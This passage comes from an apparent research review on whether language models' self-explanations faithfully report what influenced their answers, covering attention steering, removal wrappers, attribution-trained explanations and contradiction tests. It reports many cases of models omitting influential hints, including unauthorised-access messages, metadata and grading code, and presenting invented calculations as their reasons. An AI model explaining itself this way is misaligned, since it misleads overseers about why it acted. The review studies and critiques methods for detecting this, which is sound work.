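The model never receives the attribution scores. The extra attention makes a token's content more prominent while the model writes, but doesn't indicate whether the token changed the answer or was merely consistent with it. To write a sentence like "I chose D because the professor recommended it", the model must still rely on whatever it learned about explanations in training.

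### Strength at the edge of repetitive text

If α is too high, the model starts to repeat itself. Alon and colleagues measured repetition with distinct-1, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The answer is C because the answer is C" has five different words out of nine, so its distinct-1 is 56%. The researchers counted how many explanations fell below 40%.

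For Qwen, they tried strengths from 0.01 to 0.20 on 100 questions they had set aside. They chose 0.10 because low scores were fairly uncommon up to that strength and much more common above it. For Llama, they chose 0.06. In both models, the extra attention is therefore about as strong as it can be before the writing deteriorates.

This matters for the results because a repetitive explanation can pass the faithfulness test. One of Qwen's explanations keeps repeating that a Stanford professor indicates C is incorrect. It contains both keywords for the professor's opinion but explains nothing. Another alternates between two claims, that the given information suggests D and that the correct answer is A.

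Distinct-1 is only a rough measure of this problem, because longer texts repeat common words and tend to score lower. A long but mostly coherent explanation by Llama about types of social power scored 39.4%, just below the threshold. The citation rate among explanations that a reader judged coherent would better show how well the method works.

### How often explanations cited the hint

The table shows the percentage of explanations that the judge marked as citing the hint, without and with the method. The general prompt asks only for an explanation. The direct prompt asks for the true reason and tells the model to list any external hint separately.

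| Hint | Llama, general | Llama, direct | Qwen, general | Qwen, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 36.1 → 47.7 | 59.4 → 65.6 | 66.3 → 69.1 | 82.9 → 83.2 |
| Unauthorised access | 8.6 → 15.9 | 48.3 → 62.3 | 14.1 → 29.6 | 12.5 → 30.3 |
| Metadata | 3.0 → 10.0 | 7.2 → 13.4 | 11.6 → 22.3 | 13.4 → 20.6 |
| Grading code | 2.8 → 10.7 | 24.5 → 25.8 | 14.4 → 17.3 | 9.8 → 17.1 |

Every rate rose, and many nearly doubled, according to the paper, but many had started very low. With the general prompt, about 90% of Llama's guided explanations still left out the metadata or the grading code that had changed the answer. Only the professor's opinion was mentioned close to half the time.

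For Llama, changing the prompt often helped more than changing the attention. The direct prompt alone raised citations of unauthorised access from 8.6% to 48.3%, while changing the attention alone raised them to 15.9%. But the direct prompt is a leading question, because it suggests that a hint played a part. For Qwen, the direct prompt made a large difference only for the professor's opinion.

The judge and the keywords sometimes give different measures of how much the method helps. For Llama with the direct prompt and the grading code, the keyword rate rose from 35.8% to 58.6% while the judge's rate barely changed. Many of the additional explanations counted by the keywords must have contained a word such as "function" without leading the judge to conclude that the model had used the code.

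With the general prompt, Llama's citation rate rose in all 32 comparisons on four other multiple-choice datasets, counting both measures. The largest increase was from 3.0% to 35.0%, for metadata on a set of common-sense questions. With the direct prompt, 7 of the 32 rates fell, by up to 10.9 percentage points. Alon and colleagues suggest this is because they set the steering strength for the general prompt.

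The method also works on questions without listed options, although the two measures again differ. For unauthorised access with the general prompt, the judge's rate rose only from 11.2% to 13.0%, while the keyword rate rose from 11.1% to 35.2%. For metadata, both rates rose, with the judge's rate going from 5.9% to 34.1%.

An adaptive version starts at the usual strength and adjusts it separately for each explanation, which takes about seven attempts on average. For Llama with the general prompt, it raised the judge's rate from 47.7% to 62.3% for the professor's opinion and from 10.7% to 34.0% for the grading code. The sample size is unclear because the text describes 100 cases per hint type, repeated three times, while the caption of the results gives 1,000.

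The researchers also varied who gave the hint, using sentences such as "A street vendor indicates the answer is D". Llama changed its answer less often for a taxi driver than for a Stanford professor. When it did change, its explanations cited the professor in 21.2% of cases and the taxi driver in 2.3%. With the method, these rates rose to 43.8% and 13.0%. Alon and colleagues say the method can reduce this bias. The ratio between the two rates fell from about 9 to 3.4, but the gap grew from 18.9 to 30.8 percentage points.

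### Whether the gains depend on the heatmap

If the method works as intended, explanations improve because the heatmap identifies what led to the answer. But a hint such as a message about unauthorised access or a piece of code also stands out in a question about biology, and a model that attends more to the question may mention the hint for that reason alone.

Other methods change what a model writes by steering its attention without a heatmap. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) lets users mark the important parts of a prompt, then steers the model's attention towards them, which makes models follow instructions better. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes several related methods that all give chosen tokens more influence over the output. An experimenter could probably use these methods to make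 a model mention a professor, whether or not the professor had affected its answer.

A simple control would shuffle the heatmap, so that the method adds the same total attention to randomly chosen question tokens. *GrAInS* (2025), which also uses attributions to steer models, includes a comparison with random tokens. Alon and colleagues report no such control. Another test would give every token of the hint the same boost. If that worked just as well, the heatmap would be useful only for locating the hint.

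They do compare PE-LRP with two simpler ways of choosing where to add attention. One is attention rollout, which doesn't depend on which output the model produced. The other takes each layer's attention from when the model answered and adds it to the same layer during the explanation. The table shows the judge's results for Llama with the general prompt on 100 cases per hint type.

| Source of the added attention | Professor | Unauthorised access | Metadata | Grading code |
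|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Same layer when answering | 36% | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Attention rollout | 45% | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| PE-LRP | 49% | 16% | 10% | 10% |

For the professor's opinion, rollout achieves 11 of the 15 percentage points gained with PE-LRP, so most of this gain doesn't require a heatmap of the answer. For the other three hints combined, explanations cited the hint in 36 of 300 cases with PE-LRP, 16 with rollout and 9 without guidance. The researchers also gave the simpler methods an advantage by reporting each one's best result over all strengths, so the choice of heatmap does seem to matter. But PE-LRP might do better only because it puts more of its relevance on the hint, which it could do even if the hint hadn't affected the answer.

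Another comparison casts more doubt on the intended explanation. By default, the method computes the heatmap for the first token of the model's reply. In the published examples, replies begin with "Answer:" followed by a letter, so the heatmap may explain why the model wrote "Answer" and not why it chose D. When Alon and colleagues used the letter instead, the results were similar. Citations of the professor fell from 47.7% to 44.2%, and citations of the grading code rose from 10.7% to 13.5%.

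The researchers conclude that the choice of token makes little difference, which is convenient for open questions, where the answer may begin anywhere. But if the gains came from information about why the model chose D, a heatmap for a different word should help less. Perhaps the model had already chosen D when it began its reply, so the same tokens mattered for both words. Or PE-LRP may give conspicuous text a high score regardless of what the model is about to write. Heatmaps for hints that didn't affect the model's answer would help distinguish these explanations.

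The timing of the intervention matters more. Adding attention only for the first token of the explanation had little effect, and adding it only for the first sentence usually gave much smaller gains than adding it throughout. For the professor's opinion, the judge's rate was 36.1% without guidance, 38.2% with guidance for the first token, 37.1% for the first sentence and 47.7% throughout. The model therefore seems to need extra attention to the question throughout the explanation, not just at the start. One would also expect this if the method simply made conspicuous text harder to leave out.

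### Hints that made no difference

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that didn't. Alon and colleagues measure only incompleteness, because every hint in their test changed the answer. A model that mentioned everything would therefore get a perfect score, as it would on the insertion test.

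Siegel and colleagues treat an explanation as a classifier that labels each factor as influential or not. Both tests measure only the true positive rate, the share of influential factors that explanations mention. A useful explanation also needs a low false positive rate, the share of non-influential factors that it mentions.

Suppose a professor's opinion changes a model's answer to 1,000 questions and makes no difference to another 1,000. Before guidance, the explanations cite the professor in 36.1% of the first set, as Llama's did, and in 10% of the second. Guidance raises both rates by 11.6 percentage points, to 47.7% and 21.6%. The explanations are now more faithful by the hint test, but the correlation between citing the professor and being influenced by the professor falls from 0.31 to 0.27, so a citation is a slightly worse guide to whether the opinion mattered.

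The 10% is invented, because Alon and colleagues don't report how often explanations cite hints that had no effect. Their experiment includes some hints of this kind, since Llama kept its answer on 182 questions despite the professor's hint. A harder test would use hints that name the option the model would have chosen anyway. The professor and the model would then agree, and only an explanation that tracks what influenced the answer would omit the professor. The procedure never produces such cases because the hint always differs from the model's first answer.

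The paper's tests of closed models have the same limitation. Alon and colleagues collected 50 switched answers per hint type from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now superseded. They couldn't change these models' attention, so they only measured how often ordinary explanations cited the hint. With the general prompt, the judge found that GPT-4o cited the professor in 54% of cases, unauthorised access in 26%, the grading code in 14% and the metadata in none. Gemini's rates, in the same order, were 68%, 54%, 4% and zero. One explanation changes a rate by two percentage points, but both models clearly omitted the metadata every time and the code most of the time.

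More recent evidence shows why the missing comparison matters. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven frontier models questions that came with a user's suggestion and had them end each reply by naming any information they had relied on. The researchers then repeated each question several times without the suggestion to see whether it had affected the reply. When it had, nine of the models named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases.

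The other two seemed much more open. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions and GPT-5.5 credited 55%. But GPT-5 mini also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, compared with 23% for GPT-5.5. Zhou and colleagues score each model by averaging the percentage of influential suggestions that it credits and the percentage of other suggestions that it correctly leaves out. GPT-5 mini scores 53% and GPT-5.5 scores 66%, while random guessing would score 50%. On a test like that of Alon and colleagues, GPT-5 mini would look like the most faithful of the eleven models, although its statements give almost no information about what influenced it.

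Nobody seems to have run this comparison on Faithfulness Serum, and no independent replication of the method appears to have been published by October 2026. Guided explanations do mention influential hints more often, but it is unknown whether they also distinguish hints that mattered from hints that didn't.

### Mentions added to an unchanged reason

The published explanations, which the researchers selected as illustrations, show that a citation can mean quite different things. In one case, a model had to estimate 153 + 44 and wrongly chose the range from 700 to 899 after the message about unauthorised access. Without guidance, it calculated 197 and claimed that this was within that range. With guidance, it wrote that it had chosen the range because it could access the correct answer through the system. The guided explanation is clearly better because it gives the reader the real source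 of a strange answer.

In another case, a model had to work out how many footballs a team could buy for $90 at $15.60 each. The right answer is 5, but the grading code accepted only 6. In its unguided explanation, the model divided $99.50, which isn't in the question, by $15.60 and got 6. In its guided explanation, it did the same but added that the result "aligns with the validation function's expected output".

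The second version contains the keywords "validation" and "function", so it passes the keyword test. But it still presents the invented calculation as the reason and the code as confirmation, even though the code had changed the answer. A reader would learn that the code existed but not that the model had relied on it. The same happens in a question about blood sugar, where the guided explanation repeats the unguided version's medical reasoning and adds that it agrees with the metadata.

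Guidance can also remove useful information. One model was asked how many subjects a girl had studied in three hours if she spent half an hour on each, and it followed metadata that gave the answer as five. In its unguided explanation, the model calculated six, then said it was following the provided answer of five. In its guided explanation, it still disclosed the hint, saying that five was correct because it matched the provided answer, but it left out its own calculation.

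For a stricter test, researchers could ask readers whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. Readers of the guided explanation about the footballs would probably say yes, and readers of the one about the sum would probably say no.

### Changing the answer to fit the explanation

The removal wrapper, a method from Luo and colleagues, leaves the explanation unchanged and changes the answer instead. An auxiliary language model lists the pieces of information in a question, checks which ones the explanation credits, and deletes the rest. The original model then answers the shortened question in a new conversation. If the explanation for the router answer didn't mention the bold type, the wrapper would remove the bold type and ask for the label again.

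This method requires no attributions, and a hidden influence can't affect the new answer once it has been removed. This guarantee depends on the auxiliary model finding and removing the right information. The model must also credit the same information in both explanations, since anything it credits only in the first could become a hidden influence in the second.

They tested the wrapper on Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, two newer models similar in size to those used to test Faithfulness Serum. The questions ended with a user's opinion about which option was right. When the opinion changed the answer, ordinary explanations acknowledged it in 22.5% of cases for Qwen and 12.0% for Gemma, after a correction for answers that would have changed by chance. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion reduced these figures to 1.9% and 0%.

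Luo and colleagues evaluated the wrapper by measuring the correlation between how much each piece of information affected the answer and how often explanations credited it. With the wrapper, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. A large rise was likely from the start, because the analysis uses only two pieces of information per question, the question itself and the opinion, and deleting an opinion that the explanation hadn't credited brings both its effect and its credit close to zero.

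A test of simulatability is more independent. Another model predicted the answer to a related question, with and without the explanation, and the researchers calculated

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain rose from −0.08 to 0.21 for Qwen and from −0.19 to 0.13 for Gemma. If accuracy without an explanation is 60%, a gain of 0.21 raises it to about 68%. The negative gains mean that ordinary explanations misled the predictor. The wrapper's explanations seemed to help, although the confidence intervals for both models extend down to zero.

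The wrapper suits decisions where the hidden influence shouldn't count anyway, such as a candidate's gender in hiring. It can't explain a decision the model has already made, because it replaces that decision with a new one. It also doesn't correct unsound explanations. If a model credits every piece of information in the question, the wrapper has nothing to remove, and the reader still can't tell which pieces mattered.

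## Training models to report measured influence

G-Tex uses human explanations as the training target, and Faithfulness Serum does not change the model's weights. A third option is to measure which words influenced a model's answers and train the model to name them. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) tried this in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*.

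### Turning deletions into training targets

Doi and colleagues used two sizes of Tulu-2, a version of Llama 2 that follows instructions. The models labelled tweets as positive or negative, judged how two sentences relate, and sorted news articles into four topics. To find the most influential word in a text, the researchers replaced each word in turn with the marker REDACTED and measured how far the probability of the model's label ŷ fell:

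influence of *w* = P(ŷ | text) − P(ŷ | text without *w*).

They then used the most influential word to build target explanations in three styles. Suppose the model labels "I hate waking up early" as negative, and "hate" has the most influence. The attribution target is the word "hate", and the redaction target is the sentence with "hate" blanked out. The counterfactual target is a version of the sentence that should get a different label, such as "I love waking up early". Tulu-2 itself generated the new word. For each style and task, the researchers fine-tuned a model on about 50,000 targets, mixed with 10,000 examples from Tulu-2's original training to preserve its other abilities.

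The researchers edit the text as the explanation indicates and ask for the label again in a fresh session, as Madsen, Chandar and Reddy did in their test of Llama 2. They count an explanation as faithful if the label changes.

Doi and colleagues call their targets pseudo-faithful because a model's true explanations aren't available for training. The targets are only more likely to pass the test than the model's own explanations. On 1,000 tweets, 34.2% of the attribution targets for the smaller model passed, compared with 12.4% of its own explanations.

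The training targets' pass rate of 34.2% is about as high as an explanation can reach on these tweets if the test removes only one word. With only two labels, if removing the word that lowers the label's probability most doesn't change the label, removing any other single word won't either. Attribution and redaction scores on this task should therefore be compared with about 34% for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, not with 100%. The limit doesn't apply to counterfactual explanations, which can replace a word instead of removing it.

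### Gains in most settings

The table shows the percentage of one-word explanations that passed before and after training. It leaves out explanations that broke the format, for example by listing several words.

| Model and task | Attribution | Redaction | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, tweets | 12.0 → 30.0 | 10.2 → 27.1 | 17.3 → 24.1 |
| 7 billion, sentence pairs | 19.9 → 45.7 | 24.4 → 35.5 | 7.6 → 17.0 |
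| 7 billion, news | 24.8 → 19.9 | 23.7 → 32.3 | 8.7 → 24.9 |
| 13 billion, tweets | 14.0 → 25.5 | 11.0 → 20.4 | 30.3 → 59.5 |
| 13 billion, sentence pairs | 17.7 → 29.9 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 24.3 → 19.2 |
| 13 billion, news | 18.5 → 28.1 | 14.9 → 26.5 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

Scores rose in 15 of the 18 settings. Training the models on the correct labels instead of explanations rarely helped, so the gains come from the explanations and not from extra training on the task.

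Some of the improvement carried over to situations the models hadn't trained on. After learning to name the most important word in tweets, the larger model's attribution score rose by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news. It also became better at redacting and rewriting tweets, although it had only learned to name words. Redaction and counterfactual training transferred poorly to new tasks. When the models could use any number of words, only attribution training gave consistent gains at every number.

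The training also changed the decisions the models had to explain. After attribution training on news, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 53.2% for the smaller model and from 81.5% to 59.7% for the larger one, although the paper says training caused no significant drop. The researchers computed the targets once, on the original models, so many of them may not describe the trained models. The smaller model's attribution score on news also fell, possibly in part because of this mismatch.

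*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that targets of this kind can't be computed once and reused, because an explanation's faithfulness depends on the current model's decisions. It instead uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for mentioning factors that influenced its decision and omitting factors that didn't.

### Errors that training passes on

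A model that learns to match an attribution method also learns the method's systematic errors. Suppose a classifier gives full credit for either of two words, as the min(1, x₁ + x₂) network does, and a text contains both. Deleting only one of them changes nothing, so a third word with a slight effect may get the highest score. Training would then teach the model to name that third word. The test can't reveal the mistake, because it also removes one word at a time and all three words would fail it equally.

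Random errors in the labels do less harm because training on many examples can average them out, but it can't correct an error that deletion makes every time. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe internal features, using labels from an automated system. They then examined 100 descriptions that got the lowest possible score for matching the labels. Only about a quarter were clear mistakes by the trained model, and poor labels caused over 40% of the mismatches. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". The trained model correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts, while the label mentioned technical computing terms.

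### Predicting interventions on a frozen model

Li and colleagues avoid outdated targets by keeping the model they want to explain, the target, frozen. They fine-tune a copy of it, or a different model, to answer questions about the target. This explainer learns three tasks:

- describing what kind of text activates an internal feature, whose vector the researchers insert into the explainer's input in place of a word's embedding
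- predicting the target's answer after activation patching, for example when an internal value from a prompt about Rome replaces the matching value in a prompt about Paris
- predicting whether the target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "The answer is B", and what the new answer would be.

For the last two tasks, the researchers can check each report by running the intervention on the target. The table shows how often the explainer got the whole prediction right, including the content of the answer.

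| Intervention | Target | Copy of the target | Other model | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen3 8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Activation patching | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Removing the hint | Qwen3 8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Removing the hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Training made a large difference. Without it, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen questions so that the answer changed in about half.

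A copy of the target also beat the other model in all four comparisons. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain its own computation better than another model can. On feature descriptions, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, while Qwen scored 70.3 and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored at most 74.1. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with very similar internal vectors, scored 77.0. The explainer therefore needs internal vectors similar to the target's, but doesn't need to be the same model.

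*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage follows from the architecture. A model already works with vectors in its own format, whereas another model must first learn to translate them. This explains the advantage without assuming that a model has any special ability to observe itself.

### Whether the explainer looks inside

Another experiment by Li and colleagues raises more doubt about how the explainers work. They trained a copy of Qwen to predict the patching results without the internal value that the experimenters had put in. It was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.0% for Qwen with the value and 54.1% for Llama with the value. Qwen therefore kept more than half of its lead over Llama without the value it was supposed to be explaining.

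Qwen may do well partly because it can work out what Qwen would normally answer. The same strategy would help with hints, since a copy of the target can answer the question while ignoring the hint. This strategy gives useful information about the target, but it is closer to answering the question again than to observing how the target produced its first answer.

A model trained to name influential words could instead learn which words usually matter. Doi and colleagues considered whether their models relied on fixed rules. The larger model, trained on tweets, often named words such as "not", "hate" and "love" in its faithful explanations of tweets, and "Iraq", "Google" and "Microsoft" in those of news articles. They suggest this variety indicates a general ability to explain. However, anyone familiar with the two tasks could guess the same words without knowing anything about Tulu-2.

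*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested self-prediction on causes that are harder to guess. In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. When an automated investigator renamed the parameters *a* and *b*, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the mistake.

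The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moved the rate by 15 or less. The investigator had thought the edits with no effect were promising too, so a model couldn't do well just by agreeing with every plausible cause. Training improved predictions about new behaviours and even about planted hints, which the training data didn't cover. But a model trained on another model's experiments did as well as one trained on its own, so the models seem to have learned how language models in general respond to edits. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and more mixed results than training them to make yes-or-no predictions.

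Other evidence is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that explanations help more in predicting a model's behaviour when the model itself wrote them than when a different model did, even a stronger one. The advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't produce a separate reasoning trace that could give them extra information. However, a review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), cites a study in which models were no better at guessing their own sampling temperature (which controls how random their output is) than that of other models. It also cites work showing that an explainer can solve standard tests of this kind without access to the target's internal values.

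If a model has learned only what usually matters, its explanations will be right for typical decisions and wrong for unusual ones. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model so that bold text affects only one copy's labels, giving both the same training in self-explanation, and showing them the same answers. Only the copy whose labels are affected by bold text should report that it mattered. Zaman and Srivastava used pairs of copies in a similar way to test faithfulness metrics.

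Training on factors that made no difference should at least discourage a model from citing every likely cause. Zhou and colleagues do this with CREDIT, a method that trains models to state in their final answers whether the supplied information influenced them. The labels come from comparing answers with and without that information, so no person has to write them. CREDIT substantially improved these statements in four open models. Training the models to acknowledge the influence in their reasoning worked less well, because the acknowledgement didn't reach the final answer.

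### Contradicting an explanation

Deleting words can't test an explanation that depends on a fact the input doesn't mention. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, test such explanations by contradicting them. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, *FaithLM* (2024), a model answers "no" when asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The explanation is that similar poles push each other away, which isn't stated in the question. Another language model writes the opposite claim, that similar poles pull each other closer, and FaithLM adds it to the question. The answer changes to "yes", so the explanation counts as faithful. More generally,

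score = support for the original answer − support for it after adding the opposite claim.

FaithLM then uses the score to revise the explanation. A language model receives the earlier attempts with their scores and writes a new explanation that should score higher. In the 2024 version, this continues until the opposite claim changes the answer or the system has made 20 attempts. The method requires no heatmap and doesn't retrain the model it explains, so it also works on models whose weights are private.

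In the earlier experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 2 wrote explanations for answers by Vicuna-7B and Phi-2. These explanations scored much higher than ordinary self-explanations on all three datasets. This was expected because the system tries up to 20 explanations and uses the same score to decide when to stop and to measure success.

The larger problem is that a claim added to the prompt may change a model's output even if the original output didn't depend on the opposite fact. Suppose a language model labels the router answer as helpful because of the bold type, but the explanation is that the answer gives a working fix. FaithLM would add a statement that the fix doesn't work. The model might well change its label to unhelpful, which would give the false explanation a high score. If the explanation correctly cited the bold type, the added statement would be that the answer contains no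 bold text. The model could detect that this is untrue and keep its label, so the true explanation would get a low score. Repeated revision would then favour the false explanation.

Chuang and colleagues report a theoretical analysis in which the score is a sound estimate of faithfulness. Such a guarantee would have to assume that contradicting a fact changes the answer only when the model had relied on that fact. Contradicting relevant facts that the model is known not to have used could test this assumption.

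### Training the model for the test

The studies above apply attribution methods to models that were never trained to make such measurements reliable. When Doi and colleagues replaced a word with REDACTED, for example, the label could change because the marker was unfamiliar to the model. Madsen and colleagues address this problem during training. They train their model, Steerling-8B, to restore randomly masked tokens in texts. The share of masked tokens varies from almost none to nearly all, so the model learns that a mask means there is no information at that position.

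They set two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of an intervention to within a tolerance ξ:

|actual change in the logit − predicted change| ≤ ξ.

The second condition, validity, requires the intervention to produce a state that the model's training covered. Suppose the bold markers score 3 and masking them lowers the logit by 2.9. With a tolerance of 0.2, the score meets the agreement condition. But if the model had never seen a mask in training, some of the drop might be a reaction to the mask, and the test wouldn't be valid. A gradient near zero could instead violate agreement, because it predicts almost no change even if masking is valid and lowers the logit by 2.9.

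For concepts, the architecture guarantees that reported and measured influence agree. Each logit is a sum that includes the concepts' contributions, so removing one contribution changes the logit by exactly that amount. An automated system supplied over 33,000 concepts and labelled the training texts with them.

An input token's score is the measured effect of masking that token alone, so the two agree automatically. The scores may not reflect the effect of masking a group, because two interchangeable words can each score zero even when masking both would change the output, as in the min(1, x₁ + x₂) network. Training with masks can't remove this problem and might make it worse, because the model learns to infer missing words from their neighbours. A word that is easy to infer may then get a low score even if the model normally uses it.

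The concept layer appears to reduce performance only modestly. Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the layer while increasing the computation used in training about a thousandfold. The layer reduced performance by a small amount that didn't grow with scale. At 8 billion parameters, it accounts for 4% of the model. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The other models' advantage may come from their extra training, so this second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance. Both results are from the model's developers.

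Steerling-8B's attributions are scores and concept names, and someone still has to turn them into an explanation. A developer could use the attributions as targets for the kind of training Doi and colleagues tried, with less risk that the targets reflect a model's reaction to strange input. The trained model could still learn to guess the scores from the text.
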